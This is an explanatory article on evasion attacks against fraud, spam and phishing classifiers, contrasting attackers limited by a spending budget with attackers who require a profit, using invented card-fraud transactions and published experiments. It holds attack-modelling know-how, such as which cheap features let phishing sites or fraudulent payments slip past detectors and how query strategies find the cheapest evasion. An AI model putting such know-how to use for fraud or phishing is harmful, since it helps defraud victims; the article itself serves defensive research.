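# Cost-bounded and utility-bounded adversarial attacks: two models of an attacker and when each applies

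## Evasion attacks, their costs and their gains

An evasion attack is a change to the input of a trained classifier that makes the classifier give the label the attacker wants. For example, a fraudster might change the email address on a payment so that a fraud detector lets it through, or a spammer might reword a message to get it past a filter. The attacker does not alter the classifier itself. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) uses this difference to separate evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model.

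Much of the early research concerned spam. NIST credits Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek with showing, in the mid-2000s, that altered messages could defeat the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Lowd and Meek's attacker looked for the lowest-cost alteration that worked. After 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could mislead a deep neural network, most researchers measured how far an attack moves the input instead of what it costs. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) returned to costs in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. Using tabular data (records, such as payments or loan applications, with named columns), they compared an attacker who has a spending limit with one who wants a profit.

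### The classifier and what the attacker can do to it

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as fraudulent and genuine. It gives each input x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, often called its confidence, and compares the score with a threshold. Kireev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, as does *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026). If a score above 0.5 means fraud, the detector flags a payment that scores 0.83, and the attacker must alter it to score 0.5 or less. Lowering the score to 0.02 gains the attacker nothing more than lowering it to 0.49, because the label is the same.

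The attack starts with an unmodified input x, called the starting example. In a toy case from Kireev and colleagues, x is a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone. The attacker changes its features until the detector no longer flags it, producing the altered version x′.

The feasible set contains every x′ that the attacker could produce from x, whatever the cost. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and categorized the restrictions on changing x. Some features, such as date of birth, cannot change. Others have a fixed format or range, so an age must be a whole number between 0 and, say, 120. Features can also depend on one another. For example, if a record has columns for mortgage debt, credit card debt and total debt, the third must remain the sum of the other two. Kireev and colleagues simplified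 their experiments by avoiding features with such dependencies. They let the attacker set each modifiable feature to any positive number or, if it was categorical, any existing category.

In a white-box attack, as NIST uses the term, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A black-box system may return a score or only a label. The score is much more useful to the attacker because it shows whether a failed attempt came closer to the threshold.

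Kireev and colleagues assume that the attacker has black-box access to the model, sees its scores and can query it for free, which gives the attacker more than a card fraudster would have. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that a fraudster can only query the detector by making a transaction, using one of a limited set of cards that the bank may block. The fraudster usually cannot see all the features, because detectors also use totals and averages from the past transactions of the card and the payment terminal. Real fraudsters will therefore miss some evasions that an attacker with free queries would find.

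### Why distance suits images and not tables

The formulation that most work on evasion now uses came from images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as an optimisation problem. Around each input lies a set of allowed changes, and the attacker picks from that set the change that maximises the classifier's loss. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the score moves away from the true label y. For a payment that really is fraudulent, a common choice is −ln f(x), which is about 0.11 when the score is 0.9 and about 0.92 when the score is 0.4. The allowed changes are usually those within some Lp distance of the starting example:

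maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over feasible x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ r

An Lp distance turns the differences between two inputs, feature by feature, into one number, and p determines how. L0 counts the features that differ. L1 adds up the sizes of the differences, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single difference. The radius r is the limit on the distance. (Papers usually write ε for the radius, which is also the symbol for a cost-bounded attacker's budget.)

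This makes sense for images, because every feature is a pixel intensity on the same scale from 0 to 255. An L∞ radius of 8 means that no pixel changes by more than 8 steps, and the picture usually looks the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues chose the allowed set to capture this perceptual similarity, but left more comprehensive notions of similarity to later research.

Suppose instead that the features are card type, email domain and income. Card type is a category, so it has to be turned into numbers before we can measure distance. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If Visa is (1, 0) and MasterCard is (0, 1), switching from one to the other has an L1 distance of 2, an L2 distance of about 1.41 and an L∞ distance of 1. Switching email domain has the same distances, but at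 the prices Kireev and colleagues assume, a new card costs the attacker a hundred times as much as a new email address.

For income, distance depends on the column's units. A rise of $1,000 is a distance of 1,000 if the column is in dollars, but 1 if it is in thousands of dollars. Rescaling all columns to a common range removes this dependence, but the rescaled distance still doesn't reflect how hard it is to raise an income or forge a payslip.

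An Lp limit also allows records that cannot exist. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an attack can break a one-hot category: a column may hold a value other than 0 or 1, two columns may be active at once, or none may be. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from phishing detection, where the yes-or-no feature for whether a web page uses a mail link takes the value 0.5. In the same record, all of the page's links are empty, yet 20% of them lead to other sites. Some of these errors are easy to repair. The constrained attacks in Silva and colleagues' software round numbers where necessary and keep only the column with the highest value in each category. Such repairs make the record valid but leave the distance as arbitrary as before.

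Kireev and colleagues doubt that similarity is the right thing to measure. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. And if a fraudster gets past the detector by going from $200 to $2,000, the bank has lost the money however perceptible the change was. In a conference talk on the paper, they showed the field's best-known example, a picture of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an invisible change. They then showed a $267 payment in which the card changes from Visa to MasterCard, the recipient's email from epfl.ch to gmail.com and the billing country from Italy to the UK. Nobody can say whether the change to the payment is "imperceptible". Lunghi and colleagues reach a similar view from the practice of fraud detection. Investigators look at only a few suspicious transactions, so a fraudster who beats the automatic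 check usually does not need to fool a person as well.

Other researchers would keep a measure of similarity but improve it. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) defines imperceptible as statistically consistent with the original data, and reports that a standard image attack, run on the Adult dataset, produces records that visibly depart from the data's distribution. Dyrmishi and colleagues also want the altered record to keep its meaning. Changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed alters only one feature, an L0 distance of 1, but the lender would then be right to refuse the loan. Kireev and colleagues consider an attack a threat if it is feasible, the attacker can afford it, and it achieves the attacker's goal, whether or not it preserves the record's meaning.

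For payment fraud, Kireev and colleagues' position seems the stronger one, since an odd-looking payment that goes through still takes the money. It is weaker where a person or a second system checks for odd records after the classifier has passed them. But as they suggest, the attacker can still treat detection as a financial risk and subtract the expected loss from the attack's gain.

### Cost, gain and utility

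The attack cost c(x, x′) is what the attacker pays to turn the starting example x into x′. It is zero only when nothing changes. In their experiments Kireev and colleagues add it up over the features:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i from its old value to its new one, and unchanged features add nothing. The sum is a simplification because it would count the cost of a single purchase twice if that purchase changed two features.

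Unlike a distance, a cost can be asymmetric, so that raising a value costs more than lowering it. In an extreme case, Allagan and colleagues let a phishing attacker move a website's features towards legitimate values at a finite cost, but give any move the other way an infinite cost. A cost also doesn't have to be proportional to the size of the change. For loan applications, Kireev and colleagues model credit piggybacking, in which an applicant pays a person with a good credit record to share it. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and closes half the gap between the applicant's credit score and the maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

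An attack's cost can be measured in effort instead of money. Allagan and colleagues assign one unit to a change that a phishing operator can make within a day and four units to a change that takes several weeks. Ben-Tov and colleagues credit Kireev and colleagues with treating cost as financial, but object that someone has to set the prices by hand for every new application. They instead compute cost automatically from the number of altered features and the size of the alterations. This makes it convenient to compare classifiers across many datasets, but it doesn't provide the cost figure that a model of profit needs to compare with the attacker's gains.

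The gain, g, is what the attacker receives if the attack succeeds, measured in the same units as the cost. It is not the change in the classifier's score. Kireev and colleagues use the transaction amount as the gain in card fraud and the loan size in credit applications. For Twitter bot accounts they use the number of followers, which is comparable with dollar costs only if each follower is treated as worth a dollar. In most of their experiments the attacker cannot change the gain by changing the input, so a $267 fraud is worth $267 whichever card the attacker uses.

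Utility is the gain minus the attack cost. If the fraudster spends $20 on changes to that $267 payment and it goes through, the utility is $247.

A cost-bounded attacker accepts any successful evasion that costs no more than a fixed budget, while a utility-bounded attacker accepts any successful evasion whose utility reaches a required margin.

### Five flagged transactions

A small example makes it possible to compare the two attackers on the same cases. The transactions are invented, but the prices come from the card-fraud experiments of Kireev and colleagues, who used IEEECIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 transactions. Their attacker can modify three features:

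- The device type costs $0.10 to change, because ordinary software can do it.
- The email domain costs $0.20, because the attacker has to register a new address, which is hard to automate.
- The payment card costs $20, roughly the price of another card on US-based darknet markets when they wrote.

The first two figures are assumptions about effort and only the third reflects a market price.

The table lists fraudulent transactions that the detector flags in their original form. The attacker's gain is the transaction amount, which the attacker cannot change. The last column gives the minimum evasion cost, which is the lowest cost of changing the transaction so that it evades the detector.

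| Transaction | Amount (gain) | Cheapest change that evades | Minimum evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | $5 | email domain | $0.20 |
| T2 | $12 | payment card and device type | $20.10 |
| T3 | $60 | payment card and email domain | $20.20 |
| T4 | $267 | payment card | $20.00 |
| T5 | $900 | none | no evasion available |

An attacker can change the three features in seven combinations, which cost from $0.10 for the device type alone to $20.30 for all three. If we know the minimum evasion cost, we also know that every cheaper combination fails. For T4, the detector still flags the payment after a new device type, a new email domain or both, so the attacker has to buy a card. For T3, buying a card is not enough, either alone or with a new device type.

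T5 stays flagged under all seven combinations, so no amount of spending on these three features will get the $900 through. Allagan and colleagues record the minimum evasion cost as infinite in such cases. They do the same when their search, which stops at a total cost of 18 units, finds no evasion, so an infinite cost in their data can also mean that evasion is possible but costs more than 18 units.

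## The attacker with a spending limit

Kireev and colleagues write F(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, and y for the true label of the starting example. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of ε looks for

a feasible x′ with F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

An evasion that costs $0.20 and one that costs $20 satisfy a $25 budget equally well, regardless of the size of the payment being altered. The limit applies to each attack separately, so a fraudster who alters 1,000 payments on a $25 budget could spend up to $25,000.

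Labels alone are awkward to search with, so Kireev and colleagues also state a surrogate, a substitute problem that is easier to solve:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over feasible x′, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

This is Mądry and colleagues' problem with a cost limit instead of a distance limit. For a fraudulent payment, the loss rises as the score falls, so the change with the highest loss gives the lowest score. If that change fails to evade detection, so does every other change within the budget. The same starting examples are therefore open to attack whether the attacker maximises the loss or only tries to evade detection. However, an attacker who maximised the loss could waste money, for example by spending another $20 to lower a score from 0.45 to 0.10 when 0.45 was already low enough. Kireev and colleagues prefer this form to a search for the cheapest attack because it lets them reuse recent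 tools for building defences.

### The cheapest evasion

Early research set no budget and asked for the cheapest evasion. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and loses something with every departure from it. Their linear cost function is

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

where x is the ideal message and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for instance, would probably cost more than removing most other words. These prices include lost sales as well as expenses, so Lowd and Meek count as a cost some of what Kireev and colleagues would treat as a smaller gain.

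Lowd and Meek call the minimum evasion cost the minimal adversarial cost. Finding it exactly can take too many queries, so they also consider near-optimal evasions, which cost at most k times the minimum. With k = 2 and a minimum of $20, any evasion that costs $40 or less is near-optimal. Their attacker sees only labels, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. They ask whether this attacker can find a near-optimal evasion with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (for example, as the square or cube of the number of features) rather than exponentially.

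For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can do so for any k above 1. This classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker can evade it at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ.

Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold. Changing feature A by one unit costs $2 and removes 3 points, or 1.5 points per dollar. Changing feature B by one unit costs $0.50 and removes 1 point, or 2 points per dollar. The attacker can evade for $4 by changing A alone or for $3 by changing B alone, and any mixture costs between $3 and $4. In general, the minimum cost of evasion for a message G points over the threshold is G × aᵢ/|wᵢ|, where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, |wᵢ| is the number of points that change removes, and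 i is the feature that removes the most points per dollar.

This only works if the attacker can change one feature as far as necessary at a constant cost per unit. A word is either in a message or not, so a spammer can use each change only once and may need many changes. The fraudster in the card example has the same problem with T3, which needs both a new card and a new email domain. Lowd and Meek proved that with yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If all changes cost the same, though, the attacker can still keep the total cost to at most twice the minimum. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and brings it closer to the ideal spam by undoing one difference at a time, or by replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still passes the result.

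Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model, trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Each word the attacker added or disguised cost one unit. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the median attack changed 23 words to beat naive Bayes and 10 to beat maximum entropy. At least half of the successful attacks cost no more than 17% above the minimum, and none cost more than 50% above it. The attack could not start in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, because the attacker could not find any single change that altered the label.

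These evasions changed few words but took many queries. With the full dictionary, the median attack sent 261,000 test messages to the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 to the maximum-entropy filter. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000. A cost function that counts only changed words leaves out these queries.

### From a minimum cost to a budget

If we know the minimum evasion cost of a starting example, we know the outcome at every budget. Let m(x) be that minimum:

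m(x) = min c(x, x′) over feasible x′ with F(x′) ≠ y

An attacker with budget ε can evade from x exactly when m(x) ≤ ε. If m(x) ≤ ε, the attacker can afford the cheapest evasion. Conversely, if some evasion costs ε or less, the minimum cannot be higher than that evasion's cost, so it is also ε or less. On a budget of $20, the fraudster gets T4 through but not T3, which needs $20.20. (With continuous features there may be no cheapest evasion, only evasions whose costs come ever closer to some lower limit. The rule then holds for every budget except one exactly equal to that limit.)

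*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) uses this link in the other direction and finds the minimum cost by testing budgets. If the classifier flags everything the attacker could produce for $10, the minimum is at least $10, and if anything evades, the minimum is at most $10. An attacker who knows the minimum lies between $1 and $100 can test $10 first, then about $3.16 if something evades or $31.62 if nothing does, and continue until the two bounds are close together.

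Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can test whether a budget is enough to evade a classifier with at most two queries per feature, even though there are endless ways to spend it. This works if the cost is linear and the flagged region is convex, which means that any point on a straight line between two flagged inputs is also flagged. The attacker spends the whole budget on one feature at a time, first upwards and then downwards. If the classifier flags all of these inputs, it also flags every mixture of them, and so every other input within the budget. With 100 features, each budget takes at most 200 queries. Testing six budgets is enough to narrow a range of $1 to $100 to bounds within 10% of each other, so the attacker needs at most 1,200 queries.

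Lowd and Meek's single-feature rule therefore also holds for any classifier with a convex flagged region. It can fail when the unflagged region is convex, because the lowest-cost evasion may then require changing several features at once. Nelson and colleagues give an efficient randomised search for that case. If the attacker's cost is instead straight-line (L2) distance and the flagged region is convex, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

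### A total budget or a limit on each feature

Some researchers limit each feature separately instead of setting a total budget. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, let the attacker lower feature j by at most lⱼ and raise it by at most hⱼ:

xⱼ − lⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + hⱼ

One way to model the spending limit is to judge whether each change has a negligible, low, medium or high cost, and set tighter limits for the more expensive changes. Increasing a feature can cost more or less than decreasing it. For example, a Twitter spammer pays a lot to host a malicious page on more servers that resist takedown, but little to host it on fewer.

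Separate limits on each feature make decision trees easier to train. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. If that feature has its own limit, the training algorithm can compute which training examples an attacker could push across the threshold. It then places those examples on whichever side does more damage and chooses the test that still works best. A total budget makes this harder because whatever the attacker spends on one feature is no longer available for another. In an earlier method by Calzavara and colleagues, the attacker applies rules that each have a cost until a budget runs out. Chen and colleagues say that this method generally has to enumerate combinations of rules, which takes a lot of computation.

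Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits cannot capture the total cost of an attack. In the card example, a limit of $20 on each feature lets the fraudster change all three for $20.30, so T3 gets through. A total budget of $20 would rule out T3, which costs $20.20. The difference is small here because the card accounts for nearly all the cost. With 25 features and a limit of $20 on each, an attacker could spend $500.

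Chen and colleagues use separate limits only in training. To test the finished classifier, they compute the minimum total cost of evading it, weighting each change by its cost category. They tested a detector of spam links on Twitter with 25 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary training gave an average minimum cost of 0.010, and the most successful set of limits raised it to 0.106, a reported 10.6-fold improvement. Accuracy fell from 99.38% to 96.54%, and the share of harmless links wrongly flagged rose from 0.89% to 4.09%.

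An older training method, which gives every feature the same limit, produced average costs as high as 0.156, but the version that reached that figure wrongly flagged 11.96% of harmless links. At about the same accuracy as Chen and colleagues' detector (96.59%), the older method's average cost was only 0.080. Chen and colleagues' limits therefore gave a better trade-off, though not the highest cost. Allowing the attacker larger changes during training did not reliably help. When they increased the limits to about 2.7 times their best setting, the average cost dropped to 0.034.

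### What it costs to disguise a phishing site

In March 2026, Allagan and colleagues computed minimum evasion costs for phishing detectors. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features, each with a value of −1 (a sign of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (a sign of legitimacy). The attacker can only raise these values, which amounts to removing suspicious signs.

The price of each one-point rise depends on the type of feature:

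- Surface features, such as a page's links and its security certificate, cost 1 unit.
- Features such as the length of the domain registration cost 3 units.
- Infrastructure features, such as the domain's age and its web traffic, cost 4 units.

Changing a feature from −1 to +1 costs twice as much. Allagan and colleagues also tried a strict version in which the attacker cannot raise infrastructure features to +1, whatever the budget, because a short phishing campaign leaves no time to do so.

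To find the cheapest evasion, they treated every combination of feature values as a node in a graph and every permitted edit as a link whose length is the edit's cost. The search always continues from the cheapest unexamined combination, so the first evasion it finds is the cheapest. They ran it on 300 phishing sites that four classifiers had all detected. The classifiers were logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of gradient-boosted trees, and they were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate on ordinary test data.

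The table gives the results for the full set of features and two smaller sets. Where the four classifiers differ, it gives the range.

| Features and prices | Median minimum evasion cost | Sites with no evasion found | Share of edits on the three most-edited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 features, normal prices | 2 | 0% | 82–96% |
| All 30 features, strict prices | 2 | 0% | 78–98% |
| 8 features, mainly infrastructure, normal prices | 2 | 0% | 97–100% |
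| The same 8 features, strict prices | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17–19% for the others | 98–100% |
| 7 surface features, normal prices | 1 | 0% | 88–100% |

With a budget of 2 units, an attacker can raise one surface feature from −1 to +1, or two surface features by one point each. For three of the classifiers with all 30 features, Allagan and colleagues also report that between 22% and 28% of sites stayed detected when the attacker had 2 units, and only 2% or 3% when the attacker had 4.

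The low-cost evasions rely on very few features. For one of the gradient-boosted classifiers, the three features edited most often were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and where its forms send what visitors type. Allagan and colleagues' abstract describes this concentration as a share of successful evasions, but their index counts edits, and one evasion can include several edits.

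The set of eight features shows how much one cheap feature can help an attacker. Most of the eight are expensive to fake, but an attacker can get a security certificate free of charge within a day. At normal prices, at least 97% of the cheapest evasions began with the certificate. The strict prices prevented evasion by some of the sites that already had a good certificate, because the attacker could no longer improve it and had no other way to evade. The median cost of evasion stayed at 2 units because more than half of the sites could still evade for that amount or less.

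Allagan and colleagues conclude from this that, whichever classifier the defender uses, the median minimum evasion cost cannot exceed the lowest edit price if half of the detected sites can evade with one edit at that price. This follows from the definition, as they more or less acknowledge, and how much it matters depends on how many sites are that close to evading, which in turn depends on the classifier. With all 30 features, about 31% of sites evaded at a cost of 1. A classifier that gave no weight to the surface features would reduce this to zero, but would presumably be less accurate. The experiment does show that four standard classifiers, all trained for accuracy, depend on the same low-cost features.

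The dataset is old and lacks signals that modern detectors use, such as a page's visual similarity to a well-known brand. The attacker in the experiment may also be weaker than a real one, because real phishers can add misleading content as well as remove suspicious signs. Any extra options could only lower the minimum cost.

### What a defender can claim

Allagan and colleagues never estimate what a phisher earns, which would be hard to do from their data because none of the 30 features shows how much money or how many passwords a site will collect. A cost-bounded model doesn't need this information. The defender estimates the cost of each change and chooses a budget, without having to know the attacker's motive. The model therefore covers a thief, a rival who wants to embarrass the bank, and someone who alters their own data to escape an intrusive classifier, which Kireev and colleagues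 count as a beneficial use of evasion.

The model also allows a worst-case claim. If the classifier flags every feasible version of x that costs ε or less, then nobody who starts from x with a budget of ε can evade it, whatever their aims and however well they know the classifier. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender doesn't need exact prices for this, only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. Suppose the defender assumes a new card costs $15 when it really costs $20. Every attack that is affordable at the real price is also affordable at the assumed one, so a defence that holds at $15 also holds at $20.

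To make this claim, the defender has to show that no affordable evasion exists. A failed attack doesn't show this, because a better search might have succeeded. The searches in Allagan et al. and Chen et al. find the exact minimum cost, but only for the changes each search allows. T5 is safe from a fraudster who can alter the device type, email domain and card, but it may not be safe from one who can also alter the billing country.

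### Attacks that lose money

The main objection to the model is that a fixed budget does not account for what an attack is worth. T2 is a $12 payment that costs $20.10 to get past the detector. A cost-bounded attacker with $25 to spend would still attack it and lose $8.10. Kireev and colleagues raise this problem, and add that a defence that suits most examples can still allow serious losses on a few valuable ones. With a budget of $15, for example, the model treats T4 as safe, even though a fraudster who spent $20 on it would come away with $247.

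Choosing a better budget does not solve the problem, because any budget high enough to include T3, which would earn the fraudster $39.80, also includes T2, which costs ten cents less.

A defender may still want to stop T2, because somebody loses $12 whether or not the fraudster makes a profit. The fraudster might also accept a loss to check that a card works before trying a larger payment, or might spread the card's cost over several payments.

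The weight this reply deserves depends on the drawbacks of stopping such attacks. In Chen and colleagues' Twitter experiment, the more robust detector wrongly flagged more than four times as many harmless links as the ordinary one. A bank would probably lose more than it saved if it turned away four times as many genuine customers to prevent $12 frauds that few thieves would attempt. An organisation that expects sabotage has much less reason to ignore unprofitable attacks.

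## The attacker who must make a profit

A thief who compares the cost of each attack with its proceeds would leave the loss-making T2 alone. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spammer who makes this comparison. The spammer works out the cheapest change that would get a message past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than the gain from fooling the filter. Otherwise the spammer sends the message unaltered. If m(x) is the minimum evasion cost of message x and G is the gain, the spammer alters x exactly when

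m(x) < G

The gain, G, is the spammer's payoff when a message gets through minus the payoff when the filter catches it. If a delivered message is worth 15 units and a blocked one costs the spammer 5, perhaps in lost accounts, then G is 20.

In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues set the gain at 20 for every spam message. Adding a word cost 1 unit in one version, and replacing a word with a synonym cost 1 unit in another. In a third, the spammer paid 0.1 for each added character. The spammer could therefore afford 20 words or 200 characters per message. (Strictly, the rule stops at 19 words, because a twentieth would use up the whole gain.)

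They tested this spammer on a corpus with 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them in their original form. It missed 408 when the spammer could swap synonyms, 477 when the spammer paid by the character, and all 481 when the spammer paid by the word.

A defender who knows the spammer's rule can also use it to help identify genuine messages. If a message looks like spam but a spammer could have disguised it for less than 20 units, a profit-seeking spammer would have done so, which suggests that the message is genuine. A filter that used this reasoning missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer could add words. It blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two. However, the same reasoning would let through spam that a careless spammer hadn't bothered to disguise. It also requires each side to know the other's costs and gains,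 which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

### Gain, cost and margin

The gain in that model depends only on whether the filter makes a mistake, so every spam message is worth the same. Kireev and colleagues instead give each input its own gain, so the utility of an altered version x′ is g(x′) − c(x, x′). A utility-bounded attacker with a margin of τ looks for

a feasible x′ with F(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

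Because queries are free in this model, the attacker knows whether x′ evades the classifier before paying for any changes.

At the breakeven margin, τ = 0, the attacker accepts any successful attack that doesn't lose money. This is almost the same as the 2004 rule, except that this attacker would spend $60 to gain $60 and Dalvi and colleagues' spammer would not.

An attacker who requires a higher margin accepts fewer attacks, whereas one with a higher budget accepts more. The fraudster can make $39.80 from T3, which is enough at a margin of $30 but not at $50. If a classifier leaves no profitable attack for a breakeven attacker, it also leaves none for an attacker with the same costs and gains who requires a positive margin. Kireev and colleagues trained fraud detectors against margins between $0 and $500. The attacker with the $500 margin is the easiest to defend against, because they make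 only attacks that would earn at least $500.

A margin τ can represent either a minimum profit or a fixed expense, because requiring g − c ≥ τ is the same as requiring g − (c + τ) ≥ 0. A fraudster who works alone and wants a profit of at least $10 on each successful payment therefore makes the same choices as one who pays an accomplice $10 per successful payment and is content to break even.

### A separate budget for each example

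If changing the input leaves the gain as it was, then g(x′) = g(x) and we can rearrange the utility constraint:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

The right-hand side depends only on the starting example. Kireev and colleagues write it as ε(x) because it works like a budget that varies with the example. An attacker with a margin of τ can therefore make an acceptable attack from x exactly when m(x) ≤ g(x) − τ.

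The table applies this to the five flagged transactions.

| Transaction | Gain | Minimum evasion cost | Budget at τ = $0 | Attack? | Budget at τ = $50 | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | $5 | $0.20 | $5 | yes | −$45 | no |
| T2 | $12 | $20.10 | $12 | no | −$38 | no |
| T3 | $60 | $20.20 | $60 | yes | $10 | no |
| T4 | $267 | $20.00 | $267 | yes | $217 | yes |
| T5 | $900 | no evasion available | $900 | no | $850 | no |

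At breakeven, the fraudster would spend up to $12 on T2, which is less than the evasion costs. With a margin of $50, the budget is negative, so the fraudster would refuse T2 even if the evasion were free. For T4, the $20 card is well within the budget at both margins. The fraudster makes $247 in either case, because the margin affects only the decision to attack.

No fixed budget produces the same choices. At breakeven, it would have to allow T3 but not the slightly cheaper T2. When the fraudster requires a $50 margin, they accept only T4, but any fixed budget that covers T4's $20 card also covers the $0.20 email domain for T1.

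If every example has the same gain G, the utility-bounded attacker is equivalent to a cost-bounded attacker with a budget of G − τ for each example. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, every message has a gain of 20, so their profit-seeking spammer makes the same decisions as one with a budget of 20 per message, except when the cost is exactly 20.

The main advantage of separate budgets is that a defender can put the most protection where an attacker has the most to gain. A detector that has to withstand $267 of spending on T4 needs to withstand only $12 on T2. But the defender also has to estimate gains as well as costs. It is safe to overestimate gains, just as it is safe to underestimate costs. The transaction amount probably overstates the gain from many thefts, since a thief who buys goods with a stolen card has to resell them, often below their price, so it is a cautious figure for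 designing a defence.

The formula can also set an implausibly large budget, because g(x) − τ measures what an attack is worth to the attacker, who may not have that much to spend. Kireev and colleagues treat the whole loan as the gain, which suits an applicant who never intends to repay. But at their price of $10,000 for each credit-score deal, an applicant for a $400,000 loan who is willing to break even would pay for as many as 40 deals before receiving any of the loan.

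### When the attacker can change the gain

The derivation fails if the attacker can alter the amount of the payment, because g(x′) may then differ from g(x). The constraint becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x′) − τ

and each altered version has its own limit. Suppose that the detector would pass T5 if the fraudster used a new card and cut the amount from $900 to $15, and that cutting the amount is free. The card costs $20, far less than the original $900 budget, but the fraudster would lose $5.

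The minimum evasion cost also no longer determines whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose the detector would also pass T5 at $400 if the fraudster changed the email domain as well as the card. This costs $20.20 and leaves a profit of $379.80. The cheapest evasion costs slightly less but loses money, so an attacker who looked only for that one would miss this profit.

Whether the fraudster gains by raising the amount depends on what the increase costs. Suppose the fraudster raises T2 from $12 to $300, and a new card and device type still get it through. If the increase is free, the attack makes $279.90 instead of losing $8.10. But when Kireev and colleagues let their attacker change the amount, they charged $1 for each $1 of increase. At that price the fraudster gains another $288 but also pays another $288, so the attack still loses $8.10. Raising the amount can then help only if the detector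 is more likely to pass a larger payment, which may be why it made little difference to their attacks on undefended detectors. Free increases seem closer to real card fraud, at least up to the card's limit, because a thief doesn't pay the bill.

We can recover a budget for each starting example by counting any loss of gain as part of the cost:

c*(x, x′) = c(x, x′) + g(x) − g(x′)

The utility is then g(x) − c*(x, x′), and the attacker's limit is again g(x) − τ. For T5 at $15, the adjusted cost is $20 for the card plus $885 in lost gain, or $905 in total. This exceeds $900, so the attack correctly fails the breakeven test. Lowd and Meek's spammer already counts lost sales as a cost in this way.

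This adjustment is less useful when the gain can rise. For T2 at $300, the adjusted cost is $20.10 minus $288, or −$267.90. Kireev and colleagues assume that every change has a positive cost, as do many methods for finding the cheapest attack, so those methods may not work when the adjusted cost is negative.

### Enough profit or the most profit

A utility-bounded attacker accepts any evasion that reaches the margin, even if a more profitable one exists. A profit-maximising attacker chooses the evasion with the highest utility. If every evasion brings the same gain, the one with the lowest cost has the highest utility, so Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who chooses that evasion, is a profit maximiser.

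Suppose a lender would approve a $400,000 loan if the applicant either forged a diploma for $1,000 or paid $10,000 to improve a credit score. Forging the diploma would net the applicant $399,000, and improving the score would net $390,000. An applicant who requires a margin of at least $300,000 would accept either option, while a profit maximiser would forge the diploma.

Both applicants would attack, however. An attacker who wants enough profit and one who wants the most profit attack the same starting examples if they require the same minimum margin, because whenever any evasion reaches that margin, the most profitable one does too. A defender can therefore ignore the distinction when identifying which applications are at risk, but not when estimating how much attackers earn, because an attacker who stops at the first acceptable evasion may earn much less than the maximum.

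Kireev and colleagues also describe a hybrid attacker, who maximises profit but has a fixed budget:

maximise 1[F(x′) ≠ y] × max(g(x′) − c(x, x′), 0) over feasible x′, subject to c(x, x′) < ε

The term 1[F(x′) ≠ y] is 1 if x′ evades the classifier and 0 otherwise. The hybrid attacker values a $1,000 payment more than a $10 payment but has the same spending limit for each. If the gain is fixed, this attacker profits from x only when the cheapest evasion costs less than both ε and g(x). With a $25 limit, the fraudster would attack T1, T3 and T4 but not T2. This model seems to describe a small-time thief more naturally than either of the others, since such a thief avoids losses and has limited funds.

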